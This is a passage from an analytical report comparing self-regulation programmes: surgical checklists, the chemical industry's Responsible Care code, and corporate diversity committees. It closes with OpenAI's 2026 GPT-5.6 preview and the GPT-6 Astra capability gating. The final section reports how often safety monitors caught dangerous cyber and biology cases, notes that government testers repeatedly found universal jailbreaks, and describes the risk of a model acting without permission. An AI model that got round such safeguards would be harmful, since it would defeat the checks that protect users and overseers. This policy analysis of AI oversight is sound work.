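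Atul Gawande and Alex Haynes co-authored all three favourable studies. Gawande led the introduction of the WHO checklist, according to the Scottish Government's *Fall in post-surgical deaths*. This overlap makes the Ontario results more valuable, since the Ontario researchers had not taken part in the WHO study, but it is no reason to dismiss the favourable results.

### Recorded and real compliance

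Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. At each hospital, a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed the checklist. Taylor and colleagues say that nobody audited the results. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, and they recall that some surgeons there needed repeated reminders from colleagues to take the checklist seriously.

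A team can also mark the checklist complete without doing everything on it. In the eight-hospital study, data collectors recorded individual steps and found that teams still missed at least one of the six tracked steps for 43% of patients after the checklist was in use. Ontario's 98% does not measure whether teams did each step.

Compliance can be far lower when researchers check it. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, an observational study, also found shortcomings, which varied between surgical specialties.

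At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death were 77% lower than before the checklist was introduced for patients whose teams completed all of it, and 57% higher for patients whose teams did not. These figures do not isolate the effect of compliance, because skipping a checklist should not make an operation more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. Teams probably skipped it more often in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die.

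Poor compliance could explain Ontario's null result, which would be policy–practice decoupling. If teams used the checklist properly and it made little difference, the problem was means–ends decoupling. Ontario's records do not show which happened.

### Was implementation the missing ingredient?

Gawande told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists can greatly reduce deaths, but not if teams treat them as "just ticking a box". On this view, the results differ because hospitals put different amounts of work into introducing the checklist.

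| Programme | Participation | Training and support | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hospital study | Eight selected hospitals | Local leader, staff instruction, a visit from the researchers | Full-time data collector at each hospital |
| Ontario | Public reporting required of all hospitals | Left to each hospital | Hospitals' own reports |
| Scotland | Required of all hospitals | Local leaders, staff training, national meetings twice a year | Charts of checklist use in operating suites |
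| South Carolina | Voluntary | Team training, site visits, local changes to the checklist | Periodic observation with feedback |

Scottish hospitals also had to adopt the checklist, so Scotland's results suggest that a mandate does not prevent a checklist from working. The clearer difference is that Ontario did not require team training or check how teams used the checklist. But 97 of Ontario's 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or other special intervention, so the difference is in the amount of support.

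The implementation explanation is plausible, but it also lets the checklist's supporters blame any disappointing result on poor implementation. If the explanation is right, hospitals that put in more effort should generally do better, but the evidence for this is mixed. Urbach and colleagues assumed that early adopters were more enthusiastic about the checklist, yet those hospitals did no better than late adopters.

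*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme that provided team training, monitoring and coaching. Among 6,935 patients, the death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% afterwards. Infections after colorectal surgery halved, but infection rates in the other specialties did not change significantly. There were only about 30 deaths in each period, too few to rule out a substantial fall in mortality, so the study is weak evidence against the implementation explanation.

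Qaiser and colleagues are more positive about the checklist and report that death rates fell in 12 of the 13 studies they reviewed. But this count includes drops of any size, whether or not they were statistically significant, so a result like Ontario's would count as a success. Most of the studies also lacked a comparison group, and surgery tends to become safer over time anyway.

Training may also reduce harm without a checklist. Qaiser and colleagues describe a study at the University of Connecticut in which 23.6% of earlier operations had led to adverse events. The rate was 15.9% when teams were trained but did not use a checklist, and 8.2% when they also used one. If these figures are accurate, training alone accounts for half of the improvement. But only 73 operations used the checklist, so the difference between 15.9% and 8.2% could be due to chance.

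None of the four programmes in the table had a group of hospitals that received the training and support without the checklist. The training and support may make the checklist effective, or they may produce most of the benefit by themselves. After Ontario introduced a reporting requirement, reported use was almost universal, but there was no large fall in deaths within months. Scotland and South Carolina combined the checklist with training, local leadership and monitoring, and deaths fell substantially over several years. The programmes probably caused some of that fall, but neither study can show how much.

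Urbach and colleagues point out that researchers could test such programmes by assigning whole hospitals at random. Ontario's hospitals introduced their checklists at different times between June 2008 and September 2010. If the ministry had randomly chosen which hospitals started first and which also received team training, it could have estimated the effects of the checklist and the training separately.

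## Responsible Care: a safety code for the chemical industry

American chemical companies reported on their own compliance with a safety code, Responsible Care, as Ontario's hospitals did with the surgical checklist. After about 15 years, their trade association made outside audits compulsory, so researchers could study the code's effects before and after verification was added.

The code was a response to the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so a careful company could face new regulation because of a careless one. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have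 imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

### What the code required

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association's members, about 180 companies, produced most of the industry's output. Responsible Care had six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices for pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, the handling of products by suppliers and customers, and emergency planning with local communities.

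The codes specified which functions and specialists a company should have but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Responsible Care was therefore a structural change that assigned duties and required reports but let each company decide what to do about its plants.

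Every year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, since it often restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

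Supporters thought members would improve anyway, because executives of lagging companies would be embarrassed in front of their peers and could learn from better-performing companies at the association's many meetings. Sceptics thought the code would attract companies that wanted protection from blame. After an accident, for example, a member could cite the code as proof that it had not been negligent.

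### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested these expectations with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register where American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their sample covers 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large firms that owned about a third of the facilities.

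Total pounds released would be a poor measure of harm because the register includes both chlorine gas and food colouring. King and Lenox therefore divided each release by the chemical's "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action under federal law:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. Ten pounds of arsenic therefore count as 10, and 20,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol count as 4.

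Large plants also emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. King and Lenox therefore estimated the typical emissions of a plant with a given number of employees, for each sector and year, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Firms that were larger, better known or more focused on chemicals were more likely to be members in 1990. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms in dirtier sectors were also more likely to be members, as were firms whose plants emitted more than similar plants elsewhere.

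From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members' scores (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07). This gap is small compared with the standard deviation of firms' scores, which was 0.8. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the gap was 0.070 but not statistically significant. That comparison is imprecise because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

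Another of their analyses amounts to a difference-in-differences estimate. It compares how quickly firms' weighted emissions fell before and after the programme began. The annual reduction increased by 10.8 percentage points among non-members and by 1.7 points among members:

effect = 1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −17 to −2. Members and non-members had been cutting emissions at similar rates before 1990, which makes the comparison more credible, though the data go back only to 1987. When King and Lenox analysed plants instead of firms, members' emissions cuts also sped up, but by less than non-members' cuts did.

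Taken literally, these results mean the code slowed its members' progress in reducing pollution. King and Lenox suggest that it may instead have drawn outside attention to non-members, which then improved. If so, the code helped reduce pollution, but the non-members' improvement would make it look worse in a comparison of the two groups.

Weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% across the whole industry over the period, so a member could truthfully report large improvements. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

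### Correcting for who joined

Dirtier firms may find pollution harder to reduce, so members could have lagged even if the code helped them. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't otherwise influence the pollution of the plant under study.

The researchers use Dow Chemical as an example. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, complying with the code becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, so it is more likely to join. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The researchers can then compare that plant with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join.

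This works only if Dow does not use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana. Many firms own only one plant, so for the full sample the researchers used other instruments, including whether the firm had been a member the year before. Past membership predicts current membership very well, but whatever made a firm join earlier may still be affecting its pollution. The instruments passed the standard statistical tests, which can detect some invalid instruments but not all.

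An early draft of the study covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the correction for self-selection, members' plants emitted about a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. After it, they emitted 5% more, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to +12%. Most of the raw gap seems to reflect which firms joined. The corrected difference is not statistically significant, but the interval rules out a reduction of more than about 2%.

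The version published in 2013 uses a larger sample of 3,278 plants and estimates that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% and its pollution relative to size by 15.1%. Plants in the sample were reducing their pollution by 4% a year on average, so a 15.9% increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The estimate tripled between versions, which is a reason to distrust its exact size. But neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average, nor did King and Lenox.

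It is less clear why membership would increase pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that firms may treat joining as a substitute for cleaning up, or that regulators may watch members less closely. In *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found some evidence of more lenient regulation. Members had fewer planned workplace-safety inspections, and possibly milder ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. Those inspections do not cover emissions, so environmental regulators may have behaved differently.

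### Emissions and accidents

The best argument in the programme's defence is that emissions are an incomplete measure of safety. The industry created Responsible Care after a catastrophic accident, and a plant with low routine emissions can still explode. Only one of the six codes was mainly about pollution, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that managers may have put process safety first.

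The register also has flaws as a measure of pollution. Companies report their own figures, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. The register does not record how much a plant produces, so both pairs of researchers had to estimate output from the number of employees. Toxicity weights are also uncertain. King and Lenox compared theirs with weights that the Environmental Protection Agency was developing, and the correlation was only 0.43.

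Accident data are more favourable to the code. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before outside audits became compulsory. Again using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. When they matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, they estimated that it prevented 0.66 per 100.

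The two methods agree that membership reduced accidents, but one estimate is more than four times the other. For accidents involving process safety or breaches of the code, the instruments gave a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, larger than the reduction for all accidents. This could be true only if other accidents had increased or if the two estimates used different baselines, so the larger figures are probably imprecise. Even the matching estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. That is about 4–6% of the $3 billion to $5 billion that accidents cost the industry annually, according to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

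The same code could plausibly prevent accidents without reducing pollution. An accident destroys the company's own equipment and injures its staff, so managers have good reason to use any advice on preventing one. But much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the company. A code without sanctions may work mainly where it helps companies do what is already in their interest.

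### Adding outside auditors

By 2002 the association was changing the programme. The programme's defenders told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that the UN's Johannesburg summit had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme. He argued that effective programmes need both impartial checks and outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

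The details of the change come from a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*.

| Period | Who checked | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| From 1989 | The company itself | Its progress in adopting the codes |
| From 1996 | Peer reviewers, if the company agreed | Whether it had suitable management systems |
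| From 2005 | Accredited outside auditors, for every member | The management system, at headquarters and at plants |

Members had to complete their first outside audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years. To pass, a company had to have a management system and show progress, but the standard did not require a particular level of emissions.

The draft uses difference-in-differences to compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005. It excludes plants that moved between the two groups, so that changes in membership aren't mistaken for effects of certification. Members' air releases fell somewhat more than the others' in pounds, but the difference was only marginally significant and disappeared when changes were measured proportionally. Most of the difference came in 2009 and 2010, possibly because certification took a few years to work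 or because the recession affected the two groups differently.

The final study, which has nearly the same title, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019). *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either. Accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. And if the code had already prevented many accidents, certification had fewer left to prevent.

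The comparison could also understate what verification achieved. The association announced the change in 2002, and some companies had accepted peer reviews since 1996, so the years before 2005 already include part of any effect. By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the code's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things. An audit adds little if it confirms that a company does what the law already requires.

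Still, these results offer some evidence about why the code failed to reduce pollution. If members had mostly been ignoring it (policy–practice decoupling), compulsory audits should have made a visible difference. They did not, which suggests means–ends decoupling, in which companies had the management systems they claimed but the systems did little to reduce emissions. However, lenient auditors would produce the same result, and the studies did not measure how strict the auditors were.

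Certification may work better for companies that choose it. The association modelled its audits on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, in which plants certified under that standard reduced pollution more than others. Those plants had volunteered, whereas Responsible Care's members had to accept audits or leave the association. But the volunteers may simply have been more committed, as with the banks' risk committees.

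### Chemical companies and AI developers

Like chemical companies after Bhopal, AI developers write their own rules and share a reputation, so an incident at one can lead to regulation of all. King and Lenox warn that an association formed to protect a shared reputation can succeed by changing public opinion without changing its members' behavior.

If the external auditors in the White House accord only confirm that a developer has the committees and procedures it promised, they will be doing much the same job as Responsible Care's auditors, whose work had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. Auditors who test models, or check whether a developer acted on its test results, would be doing something that the chemical studies did not evaluate.

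There are far fewer leading AI developers than chemical companies, so nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. But small numbers may make cooperation easier. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which a small group of American nuclear companies inspect each other's plants. One scholar credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It twice gave its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. However, regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, whereas AI developers compete fiercely and no comparable regulator backs most of their promises.

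AI also has no common public measure comparable to emissions, and ratings of how well developers keep their own promises mostly reflect what the developers publish. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Theirs was possible because federal law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not the owner had joined Responsible Care, so they could compare members with non-members. If only the AI developers that signed a code had to report incidents, researchers could see whether the number of reported incidents fell but could not make that comparison.

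## Diversity staff and committees in American firms: a case where structure mattered

American law requires private companies with more than 100 employees to report to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission each year how many men and women of each race hold each broad type of job. Researchers can use these reports to compare workplaces that adopted a diversity measure with those that did not. The results are strong evidence that making someone responsible for a goal can change outcomes, and can do so more reliably than training people to make better decisions.

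### Seven measures in 708 workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined these federal reports with a survey that asked personnel managers which diversity measures their workplace had used, and when. The data cover 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, with a median of 25 years for each. The seven measures belong to three families:

- Measures that assign responsibility are affirmative action plans (yearly goals for hiring women and minorities, usually with an officer in charge), diversity committees drawn from several departments, and full-time diversity staff.
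- Measures against managers' bias are diversity training and evaluations that rate managers on diversity.
- Measures against isolation are mentoring programmes and networking groups for women and minorities.

The statistical model compares each workplace with itself over time and adjusts for national trends and for changes in factors such as company size, the local labour force and lawsuits.

The model estimates changes in the odds that a manager belongs to a particular group. The odds are the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share. A diversity committee raised the odds for white women by 19%. If white women held 23% of management jobs beforehand, the calculation is:

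odds before = 0.23 ÷ 0.77 = 0.299

odds after = 0.299 × 1.19 = 0.356

Odds of 0.356 correspond to a share of 26.2%.

### Changes in who became a manager

The table gives each group's average share of managers, in per cent, when workplaces adopted a measure, followed by the estimated share with the measure in place. A dagger marks a statistically significant effect.

| Measure | Family | White women | Black women | Black men |
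|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | Responsibility | 13.2 → 14.2† | 1.7 → 1.7 | 2.4 → 2.5† |
| Diversity committee | Responsibility | 23.0 → 26.2† | 1.4 → 1.8† | 2.0 → 2.2† |
| Full-time diversity staff | Responsibility | 15.7 → 17.1† | 1.4 → 1.6† | 2.1 → 2.4† |
| Diversity training | Bias | 19.4 → 19.4 | 1.7 → 1.6† | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Diversity evaluations | Bias | 16.0 → 16.8† | 1.7 → 1.7 | 2.4 → 2.2† |
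| Networking groups | Isolation | 19.3 → 20.6† | 1.4 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8† |
| Mentoring | Isolation | 21.6 → 21.5 | 1.7 → 2.1† | 2.1 → 2.2 |

Eight of the nine estimates for responsibility measures are significant increases. The 12 estimates for the other measures include three significant increases and three significant decreases. Yet by 2002, more of the workplaces offered diversity training (39%) than had a committee (19%) or full-time staff (11%).

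This ranking has exceptions. Mentoring did more for black women than plans or staff did, and networking helped white women about as much as plans did. The evidence for plans is also weaker than it appears in the table, because their effect on white women was significant only at the 10% level when the researchers allowed for errors that carry over from one year to the next.

Kalev and colleagues describe even the best effects as modest, particularly for black managers. A committee increased black women's share of management by almost 30%, but from a very low starting point. In a workplace with 90 managers, which is close to the average, a committee would add about three white women. It would take committees in about three such workplaces to add one black woman.

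### Training and mentoring with someone in charge

Training and mentoring worked better for some groups where the employer had also assigned responsibility for diversity through a plan, a committee or diversity staff. Mentoring raised black women's odds of being managers by about 35% in these workplaces but had no significant effect in others. For white women, training was associated with 7% higher odds in workplaces with one of these structures and 6% lower odds in those without.

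The researchers made 12 such comparisons, across four programmes and three groups. Four showed a significant improvement and none showed a significant deterioration. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average. But each programme improved for only one group, and networking was still associated with slightly lower odds for black men.

Kalev and colleagues explain the pattern through decoupling. If diversity is everyone's responsibility but nobody's main job, managers who also have production and financial targets tend to neglect it.

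Federal contractors provide a related test, because the government requires them to write affirmative action plans and put someone in charge. Winning a contract did not by itself lead to more diverse management. Training raised white women's odds of being in management by 11% at contractors and lowered them by 9% elsewhere. Enforcement also had direct effects. Representation in management rose for all three groups after discrimination lawsuits, and for white women and black men after government reviews of contractors.

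### How diversity staff influence decisions

Dobbin and Kalev's *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces* draws on interviews at 89 firms. A diversity manager at an electronics company near Boston described asking hiring managers, "why this person, why not that person?" A manager at a food company gave the example of having the chance to hire six women as delivery drivers and choosing none. He said having to explain such decisions "keeps you honest".

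Diversity managers also suggested places to recruit, kept in touch with local colleges and checked whether departments were using new programmes. At one company, headquarters executives spent 10–15% of their time on diversity, while managers in the units that designed and built products probably spent less than 3%. The company put a diversity manager in each workplace to keep those managers paying attention to the subject.

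Dobbin and Kalev argue that managers decide more carefully when they expect to have to justify their choices. Laboratory experiments support this, since people in simulated hiring show less bias when they know they will have to explain their decisions. The interviews are weaker evidence, because some interviewees were diversity managers describing the value of their own work. The interviews also don't show how often a question changed who got a job.

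An earlier study by Edelman and Petterson, which Kalev and colleagues cite, found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but they expanded recruitment programmes, which did. This supports the responsibility view, since an office would be expected to work by getting people to do something differently. Kalev and colleagues still found an effect of diversity staff after adjusting for recruitment programmes. If the staff had set up some of those programmes, the adjustment would understate their total effect.

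### The 2015 follow-up

Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015), in *Rage against the Iron Cage*, extended the analysis to 816 workplaces and added Hispanic and Asian managers. The paper uses the same survey and years, so it is not an independent replication. According to the text, diversity managers helped all seven underrepresented groups, but the estimates are significant for only five, with no clear change for Hispanic men or Asian men.

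The study mainly adds evidence on ordinary personnel procedures that were supposed to make hiring and promotion fairer. Job tests, for example, were meant to stop managers from favouring their friends. Without monitoring by a diversity manager or federal regulators, adopting tests for management jobs reduced the seven groups' shares of those jobs by 10–17%. Dobbin and colleagues suggest that managers resist rules that restrict their discretion. In a clear case of policy–practice decoupling that they cite, white managers at a meatpacking company in the 1950s told black workers they had failed a test that nobody had marked.

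Monitoring usually improved the results of such procedures. Of the study's 80 estimates of how monitoring changed a procedure's effect, 27 were significantly favourable to diversity and three were significantly unfavourable. Chance would produce about two of each. However, one unfavourable result was large. Job tests were associated with 13% lower odds for black men without monitoring and about 25% lower odds with a diversity manager.

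Diversity managers seem to have needed procedures to oversee. The model's estimates for black men, added together, give the following differences in odds between workplaces with and without a diversity manager:

| Procedures in the workplace | Difference in odds for black men |
|---|---|
| No tests, evaluations, grievance procedure, job postings or job ladders | −19% |
| Performance evaluations and job postings | +3% |
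| The same, plus a grievance procedure | +31% |

The −19% in the first row is not a reliable estimate, because more than 90% of workplaces used performance evaluations by 2002 and the row covers only the very few that did not. But the overall pattern suggests that a diversity manager achieves more when there are scores, vacancies and complaints to ask about.

Diversity committees did not improve these procedures, so they may work in another way. Dobbin and colleagues suggest that managers who help recruit or mentor women and minorities come to support the goal of diversity, and that this may also explain why committees succeed. If so, replacing a committee of department managers with one specialist would be a mistake. The 2006 estimates fit this explanation fairly well, since committees had larger effects than full-time staff on white women and black women, though not on black men.

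Kalev and Dobbin's *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders* similarly distinguishes "paper" policies, which often backfire, from programmes that involve managers directly. It calls diversity committees "hugely effective", which is hard to reconcile with the modest effects in the 2006 study.

### Did the committees cause the change?

Employers chose these measures, so something else, such as a new chief executive, could have caused both the committee and the change in the makeup of management. Kalev and colleagues tested for this by looking for unusual changes in the two or three years before each measure began, and mostly found none. They also repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted the measure at some point, with similar results. In the 2015 study, a test of the three years before each reform found significant changes for several combinations of reform and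 group, so the estimates for those combinations are less trustworthy, although the overall pattern held. These tests also can't rule out the influence of a new chief executive who arrived in the same year as the committee.

Other weaknesses could make the effects look too small. Personnel managers had to give dates as far back as 1971, and wrong dates would usually shrink the measured difference between the years before and after a measure was adopted. The results were similar, however, using only data from 1990 onwards. The model also partly compares new adopters with workplaces that adopted the same measure earlier. If a committee's effect grows over time, those earlier adopters are still improving, which makes the new committee look less effective than it is.

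It is less clear whether committees would work as well if a law required them. American banks that had to form risk committees showed no measurable fall in risk. Diversity committees, which had the largest effects in the 2006 study, were generally voluntary. Affirmative action plans, which the government required of contractors, had the smallest effects of the three responsibility measures. But the plans worked at least as well at contractors as elsewhere, and better for black men. The measures also worked no better at the workplaces that adopted them first, where one would expect employers to be the most committed.

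Earlier studies of affirmative action plans had mixed results. Kalev and colleagues cite Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors, in which hiring goals had a positive effect even though almost no employer met them. They also cite a study of 89 California state agencies, in which those with affirmative action programmes integrated their jobs more slowly than the rest. The agencies with programmes were already more integrated, so they may have had less room to improve.

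The measured outcome is also narrower than equal opportunity. The federal reports put every job above first-line supervisor into one category, so the studies can't show whether women and black managers reached executive positions. An employer could have improved its figures just by giving existing staff new titles. Kalev and colleagues found few of the sudden increases that retitling would cause, and excluding the workplaces that had them did not change the results.

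### Structure with something behind it

These findings count against the most sceptical view of governance structures. The survey recorded whether a workplace had a committee but not how good it was, so the average effect includes committees that rarely met or existed mainly to impress a court. The effect was still positive, and its size would be surprising if most committees had been purely symbolic.

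Even the weaker committees in the sample had three advantages, and the studies cannot show how a committee would do without them. Federal law required a yearly count of each workplace's managers by race and sex, so progress towards the goal was easy to measure. Many committee members were managers who could take proposals back to their own departments. Employers also had reason to worry about lawsuits.

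The studies help identify what might make a governance role effective. Diversity staff had time set aside for the job, received regular figures, and had contact with decision-makers. They asked for the reasons behind decisions and later checked whether anything had changed. The case of the banks' chief risk officers, who favored derivatives, suggests that the goals of the person in charge also matter.

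A diversity committee has an easier task than a bank's risk committee, because hiring and promotion decisions directly determine who the managers are. An AI developer's safety committee is in between, because it could affect the date and terms of a release almost as directly as a diversity manager affects a promotion, but the resulting harm also depends on users and competitors. The closest equivalent to the diversity managers' routine would be for a full-time official to ask the team before each release why it wants to go ahead despite its worst test results, and to record what changed afterward.

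## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026: a rollout staggered on request and one tied to tests

Researchers could compare hundreds of employers with and without diversity staff. For the most capable AI models, the closest equivalent is two OpenAI releases in the summer of 2026. In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few customers for 13 days because the US government asked it to. In September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra through a capability-gated rollout, in which the steps depend on what the model can do in tests and whether its safeguards are strong enough for that level of ability.

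### The government's request

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. An executive order issued by President Trump on 2 June set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, according to The Next Web (2026). Later that month, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, after talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Stan describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

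The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot reports that the government wanted its intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile states could use the models, and that its criteria for choosing customers were unclear.

It is also unclear how much power the government had over the list of participants. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says only that it had told the government who was taking part, whereas Altman described the government approving each customer. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* reports that the Commerce Department approved the public release. The review was voluntary, so an informal request was enough to change who could use the models.

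OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making this process routine. It argued that the process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems, and that a short preview was the quickest way to a wider release.

OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. They were available in ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, its API and GitHub Copilot, with Sol limited to paid plans in ChatGPT (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026). OpenAI had expected the preview to last a couple of weeks (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). Since the preview ended on schedule, the government presumably found nothing it considered serious enough to warrant an extension.

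The request may not account for all 13 days. OpenAI also justified a phased release by saying that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Without the request, OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June or held a shorter preview. But it said it was limiting the preview to a small group because the government had asked, so the request did affect who had access in late June.

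### What else changed in those 13 days

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) at the start of the preview and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) at the public release. A system card reports a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, so comparing the two shows whether the delay came with technical changes.

| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol or its safeguards | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
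| OpenAI's internal hacking challenges solved | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Harder challenges by the security firm Irregular solved | 19 of 197 | 19 of 197 |
| Safe responses to the most serious biology requests | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Dangerous biology test cases caught by the monitor | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Dangerous cyber test cases caught by the monitor | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general release |

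The capability results are identical. Rerunning the tests would normally give slightly different figures, so OpenAI almost certainly reprinted its June results. The match is therefore not independent proof that the model stayed the same, but there is no sign that it changed, and OpenAI would have had good reason to retest it if it had.

The figures for the cyber monitor did change between the two cards. In this safeguard, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower model then reads them and blocks dangerous answers. The share of dangerous prompts it caught rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, while the share of dangerous answers it caught fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. OpenAI must have adjusted the monitor or the test. The differences are small and go in both directions, so they are no evidence that the safeguards became stronger. The figures also don't mean that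 a fifth of dangerous requests succeed in ordinary use, since OpenAI chose difficult cases and the monitor is only one of several safeguards.

Outsiders were still looking for weaknesses during the preview. Four private organisations had started on 3 June and continued for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the public release. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. These are ways around the safeguards that work for many different requests. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it knew about, but the institute expected to find more.

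Some of these fixes probably came during the 13 days, so the preview probably involved some technical change. But testing had started more than three weeks before the preview, and the best-documented improvement was in place by the time the preview began. OpenAI's automated tests had found a jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of cyber tasks, and further safeguards had reduced that rate to zero by the time of the June card. OpenAI also said in July that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity, but the launch-day version of the July card already included that figure, as a comparison with previous models and not with the June preview.

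The GPT-5.6 preview was almost entirely a restriction on who could use the model. On 9 July the public got what appears to be the same model that about 20 organisations had been using since 26 June, with only slightly changed safeguards.

### High and Critical capability

The Astra rollout depended on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines two levels of dangerous cybersecurity ability. Both definitions refer to "hardened" (well-protected) targets.

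- A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice.
- A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

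A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs stronger safeguards while OpenAI is developing it, because an unreleased model could cause harm if it acted without permission inside the company or if somebody stole it.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same rating. To test whether Sol reached the Critical level, the company had it spend days at a time searching for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. Sol found real flaws and some components of an exploit, but never produced a complete, working one. OpenAI took this as evidence that Sol was below Critical.

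The boundary between the levels depends heavily on judgement. Irregular reported that Sol had found serious unknown flaws in widely used systems. The UK institute reported that Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But the simulated network was small and poorly defended, and Irregular found that Sol still struggled against hardened targets. OpenAI's rating fits its definition, but someone who interpreted "many" and "hardened" more loosely could have rated Sol differently on the same results.

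### How Astra passed the gate

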